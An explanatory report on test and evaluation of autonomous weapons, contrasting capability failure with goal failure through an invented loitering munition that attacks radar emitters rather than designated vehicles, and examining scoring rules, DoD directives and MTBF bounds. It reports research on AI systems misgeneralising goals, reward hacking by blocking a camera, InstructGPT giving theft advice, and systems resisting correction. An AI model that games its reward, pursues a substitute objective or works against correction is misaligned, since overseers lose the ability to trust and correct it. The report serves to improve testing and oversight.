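# Capability failure and goal failure as separate things to test for in weapons

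## Two ways an autonomous weapon can do the wrong thing

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons in the United States, defines them as weapon systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target or a specific group of targets, even if the weapon then does the searching, tracking and homing by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the Israeli Harpy drone as an early example of an autonomous weapon. It has been able to detect and attack radar emitters since the early 1990s. A recent example is the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and which can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.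 Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, an expendable drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it.

Before a military fields such a weapon, test and evaluation staff collect evidence of how it behaves under stated conditions and judge that evidence against stated criteria. The directive calls for enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts, and that it will complete engagements in line with the intentions of commanders and operators. Assurance is the wider work of justifying that confidence to the people who will be accountable for the weapon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which in June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, requires assurance that military AI is reliable, robust, steerable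 and controllable. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. US policy therefore already distinguishes reliability from steerability, which a single test score can easily conflate.

### Programmed and trained systems

Weapons testers developed their methods on programmed systems. In 1991 a software timing error in a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran kept it from intercepting a Scud, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. According to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, incidents like these drove decades of investment in testing and verification. That investment has worked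 reasonably well for conventional software because engineers can trace the explicit rules the software follows.

A trained system has no such rules to trace. Its developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the network's outputs score well. This score is the training signal. It is usually called the reward in reinforcement learning, where the system learns by trial and error. Training produces a policy, which maps what the system observes to what it does. The training conditions are the range of situations in which the procedure computed the score. The policy contains no written objective for an engineer to check.

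Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of the same network can both score well in training and then behave differently in situations not included in training. Which one a developer gets depends partly on the network's built-in bias toward some solutions and partly on chance, such as the random numbers used to start training.

### An invented munition

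This example and its numbers are invented. A commander designates one vehicle for a loitering munition to find and attack. The intended objective (what commanders and designers want the system to bring about, including its limits) is to destroy the designated vehicle and nothing else. Testers fly 300 one-hour sorties, and in all of them the designated vehicle is also the only vehicle with an active radar.

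The munition has two versions. Version A attacks the designated vehicle, while version B attacks the radar emitter, whichever vehicle carries it. Both have the same sensors and flight controls, and brief retraining would make B attack designated vehicles. On any sortie, each version identifies its own target with probability 0.95 and otherwise holds fire.

Over the 300 test sorties, either version would on average attack 285 times and hold fire 15 times, and every attack would hit the designated vehicle. "Attack the emitter" is a substitute objective, meaning one that differs from the intended objective but produces the same behaviour in testing. The test programme contained no separating cases, which are situations where the two objectives require different actions. In the field, the emitter is not the designated vehicle in 20% of sorties.

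On paper, this munition is semi-autonomous because an operator selects the target. The Department of Defense requires senior review for autonomous weapons, except in a few listed uses, but not for semi-autonomous ones. Version B, however, picks its targets from a general class, which the department's directive does not accept as a "specific target group" selected by an operator. B would therefore act as an autonomous weapon in the field without having gone through senior review.

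### Capability failure and goal failure

A capability failure occurs when a system fails at the task it was built for or is pursuing, for example by crashing, misclassifying an object or performing below its normal level. A goal failure occurs when a system competently pursues an objective other than the intended one. If either munition fails to detect its target and holds fire, it has a capability failure. If B finds and hits an emitter that is not the designated vehicle, it has a goal failure, even though every component worked.

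Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first formally stated the distinction between capability failure and goal failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They studied agents, trained programs that act in an environment, in simple video games. One agent had learned to run to the end of each level instead of collecting the coin that usually lay there. In their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimise a different reward. They call the reward from training the intended objective and the reward the agent appears to optimise the behavioural objective.

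To make "acting capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the path that a system takes. One explanation treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward, and the other treats it as a device, a fixed rule that pursues nothing:

P(path | agent) = sum over candidate rewards R of P(path | R) × prior weight of R

P(path | device) = sum over candidate rules d of P(path | d) × prior weight of d

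If the reward is low and the agent explanation makes the observed paths more probable on average, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. Langosco and colleagues tested this on a small grid. One path led efficiently to where the goal had been in training, although the goal had since moved, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was 0.067. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments, so weapons testers can use the idea, but the paper does not give them a working tool.

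Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must also be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation. If it is not, they count the failure as one of capability. They provisionally define "capable" to mean that developers could tune the system to do the task well quickly, compared with teaching it from nothing. If B had no camera and could sense only radar, its strikes on the wrong vehicles would look the same from the ground, but the failure would be one of capability because B could not have done what the commander asked.

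One of their experiments produced both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. When they left its view alone and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the new bot around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe them. It scored far below a policy that moved at random.

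"Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour. Shah and colleagues define a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as doing that task well. The system does not need to represent the goal internally or want to reach it, so the munition example does not assume consciousness or malice. To say that B has the goal of attacking emitters is to predict where it will go when the emitter and the designated vehicle are in different places.

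Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) instead draw the line by what the system knows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* separates mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They expect ordinary safety engineering, including testing, to reduce mistakes drastically, and they propose other methods for misalignment, such as better oversight during training and monitoring afterwards. Their sense of "knowingly" is broad enough to include an instinctive bias picked up in training, so their distinction is close to the one above. The definition by competence is easier to use for a munition, because a tester can observe what the weapon does but has no good way to establish what it knows.

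### Where a wrong goal comes from

Sometimes the training signal is at fault. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match what the designers prefer, and defines reward hacking as getting a high score by exploiting the mismatch. In the example the paper cites, people watched a simulated claw through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. Version B could have come about in the same way. If the developers logged a hit in training whenever the munition struck a source of radar emissions, because emissions are easy to record, the score would have rewarded attacking emitters.

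An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward signal if more than one goal fits that signal in training. In another of the 2022 experiments, an agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one each time a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points. The researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include periods without monsters, did not do this. In the short episodes, "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" led to much the same behaviour. The equivalent for the munition is training that correctly rewards only strikes on the designated vehicle, but always shows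 that vehicle with its radar on.

Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for this second route. Training must be varied enough for the system's skills to carry over to new situations, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but not later. Neither makes the failure certain, but both are common in practical problems. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to settle on a proxy when it is easier to learn, for instance because it relies on a simpler feature. An active radar is a strong, simple cue, and plausibly much easier to learn than matching a vehicle to a commander's designation.

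Goal failure can come from a flawed signal or from a correct but ambiguous one, and the term "goal misgeneralization" covers only the second case. In their 2022 paper, Shah and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind, the design objective, which they build into the score, and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system does. A flawed signal means that the design objective differs from the ideal one, while an ambiguous signal allows the revealed objective to differ from the design objective.

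A tester can distinguish the two faults using the developer's own scoring. If the signal was flawed, B still earns full marks when it hits the wrong vehicle. If the signal was sound, B's score drops at the first separating case it meets. The first fault calls for a corrected score and the second for more varied training. Outsiders cannot always tell which fault they are seeing. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, and Shah and colleagues left open which fault was responsible. Its training may have included few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted nearly all of it. But its developers had also told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so the ratings may have favoured such advice.

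### How the two kinds behave differently

Improving a system's capabilities is the natural remedy for a capability failure, but it can make a goal failure worse. CNAS lists this as the first of three differences between a wrong goal and ordinary unreliability. Ngo and colleagues show the mechanism in a system that plans by using one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to rate those results. Better predictions make the system less clumsy, but they also make it more effective at reaching the wrong result if the ratings are biased. The table shows the same effect in the munition, giving the average outcome of 1,000 field sorties at the original identification probability and then with an improved seeker.

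| Version | Probability of identifying its own target | Attacks on the designated vehicle | Attacks on another vehicle | Fire held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 950 | 0 | 50 |
| A | 0.99 | 990 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0.95 | 760 | 190 | 50 |
| B | 0.99 | 792 | 198 | 10 |

The better seeker gives version B 32 more correct attacks and 8 more wrong ones. If a wrong attack does more than four times as much harm as a correct attack does good, the upgrade reduces the weapon's value. CNAS is similarly careful, writing that improvement "might" worsen outcomes. However good the seeker is, one in five of B's attacks hits a vehicle that no one designated.

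The fault can also go undetected throughout development, because the wrong objective produces correct-looking behaviour under test conditions. Another 3,000 sorties against designated vehicles with their radars on would make the 0.95 estimate more precise but still not distinguish A from B. If the testers had drawn their 300 sorties from field conditions instead, about 60 would have separated A from B, and B would have attacked the wrong vehicle in about 57 of those.

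Nobody knows how often real weapons have this fault. The experiments behind the idea were mostly done in games, and Shah and colleagues say they designed many of theirs to display the failure. The results therefore show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. CNAS argues that military use may make the failure more likely, because war tends to create situations that training did not cover and an enemy tries to create more of them.

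The remaining difference is that a wrong goal produces the same error each time. If version A holds fire and its misses are independent of one another, a commander who sends a second munition raises the chance of hitting the designated vehicle from 0.95 to 0.9975. With version B in a separating case, the second munition goes for the same emitter as the first, and the chance of hitting the designated vehicle stays at zero no matter how many follow. CNAS adds that a system with a wrong goal may work against attempts to correct it. That concern fits systems that act over long periods, such as the logistics software in its example, better than a munition that flies once. But an enemy who works out what B responds to can exploit its regular error by switching off the radar on the vehicle he wants to protect and leaving a transmitter running on another.

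## Writing down what counts as a failure

A metric includes only the events that people have agreed to count. Mean time between failures, for instance, is operating time divided by the number of events scored as failures. If the scoring rules don't count attacks on the wrong vehicle as failures, version B of the munition can attack the wrong vehicle on every other sortie without lowering the figure. US weapons programmes call these rules the failure definition and scoring criteria. Writing them is the tester's first task, because they determine what the data collectors look for and what every later calculation includes.

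### From a test incident to a score

The programme office buying the weapon, a representative of the units that will operate it, and the independent evaluator who will judge the results normally agree on the rules for scoring failures. They list the weapon's essential functions, such as flying, searching and attacking, and state how far each must degrade before an event counts as a failure. Army programmes commonly distinguish a system abort, which ends or prevents the mission, from an essential function failure, which degrades something the mission needs without ending the mission. The rules also state which causes scorers will count against the weapon and which they will count against the operator, the maintenance crew or the test range.

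The groups need to agree on what counts as a failure before the test because their interests diverge afterwards. A programme office with a schedule to keep has reason to blame the operator for an awkward event, and the manufacturer has even more reason. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction that governs testing under realistic combat conditions, therefore allows the manufacturer's employees to take part only as far as they would help to operate, maintain or support the weapon on real missions.

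During the test, data collectors write an incident report whenever something out of the ordinary happens, recording the time, the conditions, what the weapon did and how the crew responded. A scoring conference, made up of the same three groups, then reviews each report. Its members first ask whether the event was a fair test of the weapon. If the range lost power, or the crew flew in a way that no unit would, they score a "no test" and leave the event out. Otherwise, they ask whether the weapon lost an essential function. If not, as with a loose panel that affects nothing, they score a non-failure. If so, they score a failure, grade its severity and attribute it to a cause.

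The 2024 instruction also requires a "formal data scoring process and criteria" for deciding whether data from earlier, combined tests are good enough to use in the operational evaluation. A programme can meet this requirement without having any rule about wrong attacks. The requirement is still useful for trained systems, because testers must re-examine data they have already accepted if later hardware or software changes may have affected those data. If developers retrain the munition halfway through the programme, the data from earlier sorties come from a different weapon.

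Software makes the rules harder to write because a program can fail while it is still running. It can deliver a target position too late to be useful, keep repeating an old sensor reading, or report normal status after a function has stopped. A rule that counts only crashes and restarts misses these capability failures. An engineer can find each of them by comparing the output with the specification, but Version B's output passes that comparison if the specification says only that the munition shall find a target and attack it.

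### Three incidents from the munition

Suppose the rules define a failure as any hardware or software malfunction that prevents the munition from completing its search and attack. A flight computer crash clearly fits this definition, so the conference scores it as a failure.

It is less clear whether a missed target counts as a failure. The munition searched for an hour, did not identify the designated vehicle and held fire. The designers expected this on 5% of sorties and no part malfunctioned, so the conference will probably classify the miss under identification performance, which testers report elsewhere.

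When version B attacks the wrong vehicle, these rules do not count it as a failure, because nothing has malfunctioned and the munition has completed both its search and its attack. If the data collector's form records only whether the munition attacked a target, there may not even be an incident report. Members of the conference who do notice the event could still blame the operator for a poor designation or score it a "no test". Suppose that on a 301st sortie a range worker has left a radar running on a second vehicle, and B attacks that vehicle. The test plan called for one emitter, so the conference would have a respectable reason to discard the sortie, even though it is the only separating case in the programme.

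The table gives the average number of failures under three possible definitions. It leaves out crashes, for which the example has no figures.

| What counts as a failure | A, 300 test sorties | B, 300 test sorties | A, 1,000 field sorties | B, 1,000 field sorties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malfunctions and missed targets | 15 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| Malfunctions, missed targets and attacks on anything not designated | 15 | 15 | 50 | 240 |

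A and B differ only in the last row, and only in the field. A better definition would not have changed the results of the original 300 sorties, because they contained no separating cases. Separating cases alone would not have been enough either. If testers had flown the 300 sorties in field conditions but used the middle definition, they would have recorded B's 57 or so wrong attacks as successes.

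### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

A programme can base its definitions on the glossary in the US directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, but the current edition may change. The directive was last updated in January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A June 2026 White House memorandum allowed 90 days for a new version, a period that ended in early September. The update was still pending when Just Security published its analysis on July 24. The memorandum also orders a review every year, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. A programme that borrows the directive's definitions should therefore record which edition it used. The definitions discussed here are from the January 2023 edition.

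The 2023 edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defines a failure as a real or perceived loss or degradation of intended functionality, or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Its glossary lists possible causes, including human error, faulty code, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of US military operations. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

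The directive's glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, and adds that this does not mean never engaging. A munition that holds fire when in doubt may fail its mission, but it causes no unintended engagement. By this definition, the narrow rules in the munition example are backwards, because they count a harmless crash as a failure but not an attack on the wrong vehicle.

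An evaluator could object that goal failure needs no special treatment, because version B does not perform as intended and its wrong attacks are therefore already failures. This is a correct reading of the words. The phrase "as intended or designed" even covers a flawed training signal. If the developers built a score that rewarded hits on emitters, B performs as designed but not as intended, and failing on either count is enough. A programme office might reply that B is not *unable* to attack designated vehicles, since brief retraining would make it do so, but a conference would be very unlikely to accept that a weapon that hit the wrong vehicle had performed as intended.

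These terms are hard to apply because someone first has to notice the failure, and B's own record of an attack on the wrong vehicle looks exactly like its record of a success. In both cases, B detected a target, tracked it, dived and hit it. People can identify the error only by comparing independent evidence of which vehicle B hit with the commander's designation.

The scorers also have to know what the munition was intended to do. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government teams that test weapons during development, warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable or poorly defined. If the munition's requirement reads "destroy enemy air defence vehicles", an attack on any enemy radar vehicle meets it, and the scorers have no basis for calling B's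 behaviour a failure. The guidebook also says that when no human controls a weapon, responsibility for safety shifts from its user to its designers, developers and testers. An autonomous munition has no operator to make up for a vague requirement with common sense, so the scorers have to rely on the written requirement.

The definition of an unintended engagement has another gap, because it refers to the targets of US military operations in general. If B strikes a second enemy radar vehicle, a programme office can argue that US forces were trying to destroy such vehicles anyway. But the commander may have had good reasons to leave that one alone, such as nearby civilians or the intelligence value of its transmissions. A programme can close the gap by defining the intended target for each sortie in its own rules.

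So the objection is partly right. To score a failure, the conference needs a rule that defines the event, a record of the intended target and evidence of what the weapon attacked. It does not need the word "goal" in its scoring rules or a theory of what the weapon is pursuing.

### The manual for testing AI systems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. These include measuring how often a system correctly performs its assigned tasks and how often it "performed unintended tasks". The second measure is close to a count of goal failures, but it appears in a list of points about human-machine integration, just before response time and workload, and the manual gives no rule for recognising an unintended task. When B attacks an undesignated emitter, scorers who describe the task as "attack a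 vehicle" will record a correctly performed assigned task, while those who describe it as "attack the designated vehicle" will record an unintended one.

The manual names three standard measures for a system's AI model. Accuracy is the percentage of the model's classifications that are correct. Precision is the share of its positive classifications that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. All three depend on what the scorers treat as the right answer. Out of 1,000 field sorties, B attacks on 950 and hits the designated vehicle on 760. If only the designated vehicle counts as correct, precision is 760/950, or 80%. If any vehicle with an active radar counts, precision is 100%. The manual also tells programmes to explain how they will derive further metrics that fit the system and its mission. A tester can cite this when asking for a measure that is sensitive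 to a wrong goal, but the manual does not require the programme to choose one.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answer. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI", though the department intends to update it when test procedures for these mature. It therefore excludes many of the systems in which researchers have demonstrated goal failure. The coin-collecting and apple-collecting agents learned by reinforcement learning, and so, plausibly, did the part of the munition that decides where to fly and what to attack. The manual would cover an image classifier in the munition's seeker, but not that part. The directive and the 2024 instruction would still require the munition to be tested, but the testers would have to write their own procedures for the part the manual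 excludes. The department's 2025 guidebook covers machine learning in general, but it is not binding.

The manual does require test teams to document unexpected or emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that nobody programmed and that arise from the interaction of a system's components. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. A tester who loses the argument at the scoring conference can therefore still record B's attack during the 301st sortie. The record does not change any metric, but it gives the next tester a reason to repeat that sortie deliberately.

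### Accidents in which nothing broke

Safety engineers dealt with a similar problem long before neural networks. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that reliability and safety are different properties, and that a system can have either without the other. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires for a given time under given conditions, while a system is safe if it does not cause accidents.

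One of her examples is a chemical plant where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water to the reactor's condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all its settings unchanged if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. When a signal showed that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer did both. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow of water stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the atmosphere. Every component, including the software, had worked as specified.

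Counting malfunctions at that plant would have given zero, as it would for version B. But the plant's fault was in a written requirement, which a reviewer could have read and questioned. "Attack the emitter" does not appear in any of the munition's documents, so reviewing the requirements alone would not reveal the fault. Leveson's argument also works in the other direction, since a munition that holds fire too often is unreliable, but holding fire does not endanger anyone near the target.

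Directive 3000.09 requires weapons programmes to apply MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense standard for this kind of work. Engineers begin with hazards, which are conditions that could lead to unintended death, injury or damage, and normally rate each one by its severity and probability. For software, they replace probability with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. They combine this with the severity of the possible accident to set how much analysis and testing the software must go through. According to the standard, the probability that a single software function will fail is very hard to determine and cannot be based on historical data, as it would be for hardware.

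The standard has five categories of control. The lowest is for software that has no effect on safety. The highest, called "autonomous", is for software that controls dangerous hardware when no person or other safeguard could detect the danger and intervene in time. The directive defines autonomy differently and treats the munition as semi-autonomous, but the munition's attack software falls into the standard's highest category unless a person or another safeguard can stop a wrong attack after launch. Because such an attack could kill people, the software needs the most rigorous treatment: analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety-specific testing.

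This method suits goal failure better than counting malfunctions does. An engineer can list "munition attacks an undesignated object" as a hazard without assuming that a part breaks or guessing how often the attack will happen. The prescribed checks are less suitable because a trained network has no written objective for a code review to find, so the programme has to rely mostly on safety testing. The standard determines how thorough that testing must be, but the programme still has to work out when B would attack the wrong vehicle.

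### A failure definition for the munition

The following rules would count B's wrong attacks.

1. **Intended result.** The munition destroys the vehicle that the commander designated for this sortie and attacks nothing else. If it cannot find that vehicle, it holds fire.
2. **Evidence.** Test staff record the identity of the designated vehicle before launch. Trackers on every vehicle and cameras on the range establish what the munition attacked. The munition's own data are not sufficient.
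3. **Wrong attack.** The munition begins its final dive towards, or hits, anything other than the designated vehicle. Scorers count the event even if no part malfunctioned and even if the object would have been a lawful target.
4. **Loss of function.** A crash, restart or other malfunction stops the munition from continuing its search or attack.
5. **Missed target.** The designated vehicle is in the search area, and a working munition ends the sortie without attacking anything.
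6. **No test.** Scorers may exclude a sortie only for a reason that they could have given without knowing what the munition attacked. An unplanned vehicle or transmission is not a valid reason if it could also occur in the field. Any wrong attack that they do exclude stays in the test report, with the reason.
7. **Unresolved.** If the evidence does not establish what the munition attacked, scorers do not record a success.
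8. **Cause.** Scorers decide which of these events occurred before they discuss why.

Under these rules, a flight computer crash counts as a loss of function, and the sorties on which each version would hold fire, 15 on average, count as missed targets. B's attack on the 301st sortie counts as a wrong attack, and the scorers include it because enemy vehicles with stray transmitters are common enough in war. The programme office has as much to gain as anyone from the rule on operator error. If an operator designates the wrong vehicle by mistake and the munition destroys it, the scorers do not count this as a failure of the munition, because it attacked the vehicle the operator designated.

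Rule 3 also covers a capability failure in which a guidance fault sends version A into a neighbouring vehicle. The rule is deliberately broad because a scoring conference can usually establish what a weapon hit but seldom has the evidence to explain why, and a dispute about causes should not delay the count.

The commander may disagree with rule 1. If any enemy radar vehicle is an acceptable target, the intended objective is to attack emitters, version B is the right munition, and the rule should be rewritten before the test. It is much better to discover this disagreement while drafting the rules than after a strike.

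Testers should report wrong attacks, losses of function and missed targets as separate totals. With the improved seeker, B's combined total over 1,000 field sorties falls from 240 to 208 even though its wrong attacks increase, so the combined total alone would make the upgrade look like an improvement.

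## What mean time between failures measures and what it misses

If the munition's rules count missed targets as failures, each version has about 15 failures in 300 one-hour sorties, so its mean time between failures is about 20 hours. If only wrong attacks count, neither version has any failures, so the mean is undefined. Testers can still work out how high the failure rate might be, but only with a model of how failures occur over time.

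### The constant-failure-rate model

The standard model assumes that a working system is equally likely to fail in the next hour no matter how long it has already run. Call that rate λ. To complete a mission of t hours, the system has to survive every short stretch of it in turn. If an engineer cuts the mission into n equal stretches, the chance of surviving all of them is about (1 − λt/n)^n, and as n grows this approaches an exponential curve:

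R(t) = exp(−λt) = exp(−t/MTBF)

Here the reliability R(t) is the probability of running for t hours without a failure, and the mean time between failures (MTBF) is 1/λ. A system with an MTBF of 100 hours has a 99% chance of running for one hour without a failure, but only a 37% chance of running for 100.

*Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, uses the formula to convert mission requirements into MTBFs. A howitzer that must have a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission needs an MTBF of 62.5 hours. A bomb needs an MTBF of 199 hours to have a 99% chance of surviving a two-hour flight. But no single bomb will fly for more than 50 hours, so DOT&E considers a 200-hour requirement unreasonable.

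Defence analysts who use the model normally assume that a repair makes an article as good as new and that all the articles share one distribution of failure times. For single-use weapons, such as missiles, they usually record success or failure on each trial instead. The National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015) also describes a hybrid method, in which aircraft carry cruise missiles without active warheads for long periods to collect flight hours, while separate trials cover launch, target recognition and detonation. This is a sensible way to test engines and electronics, but a loitering munition could gain a thousand flight hours this way without choosing a target. Anyone interpreting a long MTBF therefore needs to know how many of the hours included a decision to attack.

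### What a test without failures can support

After a test with no failures, testers ask how unreliable the system could be and still have a reasonable chance of producing that result. If they set "reasonable" at 5%, the answer is a 95% confidence bound. For T hours of operation, they look for the MTBF at which a clean run would have had a probability of exactly 5%:

exp(−T/MTBF) = 0.05, so MTBF = T / ln 20 ≈ T / 3

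For n separate trials, each with the same probability p of failure, the same reasoning gives:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a munition flies 300 one-hour sorties without a wrong attack, testers can be about 95% confident that its mean time between failures (MTBF) is at least about 100 hours, meaning it makes a wrong attack on at most about 1% of sorties. A munition with a shorter MTBF would have less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a wrong attack.

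Nuclear safety assessors use the same calculation. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes how testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the computer that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British power station. They wanted to support the claim that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. At 99% confidence, that takes about 4,600 demands with no failures.

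The arithmetic is easy, and nearly all the difficulty lies in four assumptions about the test.

**Trials are independent.** The Sizewell computer resets after every shutdown, so each test starts afresh. But if a crew flies the munition 300 times along the same route past the same parked vehicles, the network receives nearly the same input each time and will probably respond in nearly the same way. Those sorties may provide only as much evidence as a few dozen independent ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation and still get a conservative bound after a test with no failures. This method accounts for repetition, but not for situations that the test left out.

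Mean time between failures assumes that the process is stable, so retraining the munition restarts the count. Some systems also change without retraining. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that the system's objective stays the same. They argue that software agents weaken this assumption because they accumulate memory as they work and their objectives may shift under operational pressure. The assumption is safer for the munition because its policy is fixed before launch.

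Mean time between failures is accurate only if someone sees and scores every failure. This is fairly easy at a reactor, because every simulated incident should end in a shutdown. It is harder for the munition, because the right answer changes with each designation.

A mean time between failures estimated from one test applies to actual use only if the test conditions resemble that use or analysts extrapolate statistically. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that two people can run the same program and experience different failure rates because one of them seldom supplies the inputs that trigger its fault. The National Research Council writes that there is "no such thing as a single true" mean time between failures for any system.

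### The munition's 100 hours

Even if the 300 sorties are independent, nobody retrains the munition and the scorers would catch any wrong attack, both versions get a lower bound of 100 hours and an upper bound of 1%. Version A is better than these bounds suggest, since it never attacks the wrong vehicle. In the field, version B makes a wrong attack on 0.20 × 0.95 = 19% of sorties, or about one every five hours.

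DOT&E asks test planners to consider consumer risk, the probability of accepting a bad system. The 95% bound is supposed to keep that risk below 5% for any munition that makes wrong attacks on more than 1% of sorties. B makes them on 19% of sorties in the field, yet it is certain to pass. If the testers had drawn their 300 sorties from field conditions, B's chance of completing them without a wrong attack would have been 0.81^300, which is less than one in 10^27.

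The general reason is a short piece of algebra. Divide everything that can happen on a sortie into situations, numbered i. Let f_i be the share of field sorties in situation i, t_i its share of test sorties, and q_i the probability that the munition fails in it. Then:

field failure probability = sum of f_i × q_i

test failure probability = sum of t_i × q_i

Each term in the field sum equals the matching term in the test sum multiplied by f_i / t_i. If S is the largest of these ratios, no term grows by more than S, and so:

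field failure probability ≤ S × test failure probability

Bishop and Povyakalo derive the same factor for confidence bounds. After a test with no failures, the bound for the field is the usual 3/n multiplied by S. If testing matches the field, S is 1. If a situation occurs in the field but never in testing, its ratio has a zero denominator, S has no limit, and the test provides no evidence about failures in that situation. A tester who knew the munition's test had omitted a fifth of field conditions could claim only that wrong attacks would occur on at most about 20.8% of sorties, which is all of the untested 20% plus 1% of the other 80%. B's 19% is within that limit.

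A situation that was tested only a few times can still raise the bound a lot. In one of Bishop and Povyakalo's examples, a system passes 3,000 tests, but only 6 of them cover one class of demand. If that class might make up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, S is 51, and the bound rises from about 0.1% to about 5%. Another 300 tests of that class would lower it to about 0.2%. Testers who have a list of the classes can easily add those tests. Nuclear engineers work from a list of plant incidents, but the munition's testers had no obvious reason to list "the emitter is not the designated vehicle".

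Flying more sorties of the same kind does not change S. Another 3,000 clean sorties would lower the calculated bound from 1% to about 0.09%, but B's field rate would stay at 19%.

The table shows how B's average results change if some of the 300 test sorties are separating cases.

| Separating cases among 300 sorties | S | Wrong attacks in testing | Wrong attacks per test sortie | Wrong attacks per field sortie |
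|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 | 0% | 19% |
| 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.85 | 0.95% | 19% |
| 60 | 1 | 57 | 19% | 19% |

With a single separating case, B would probably make one wrong attack, which the report would show as a rate of 0.3%. The 95% upper bound would rise only to about 1.6%, so B would still meet a requirement of, say, no more than 2%. If 1% of the sorties were separating cases, B would make about three wrong attacks, a rate just under 1%. A reader could easily take either rate for occasional misidentification, although B would have attacked the wrong vehicle in nearly every separating case.

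Testers can include a larger share of separating cases than occurs in the field and still estimate the field failure rate. They can use the method Zhao describes, which tests failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and then weights the results by their real frequency. If 150 of the 300 sorties were separating cases, B would make wrong attacks on about 95% of those 150, and multiplying by the 20% share of such cases in the field gives a rate of 19%. The programme needs a good estimate of that share, though, and an enemy who has worked out what attracts B can raise it.

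### Very low failure rates

Even a perfectly representative test needs many sorties to show that wrong attacks are rare. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate of at most one wrong attack in 10,000 sorties requires 30,000 sorties without one, and showing at most one in a million requires 3 million.

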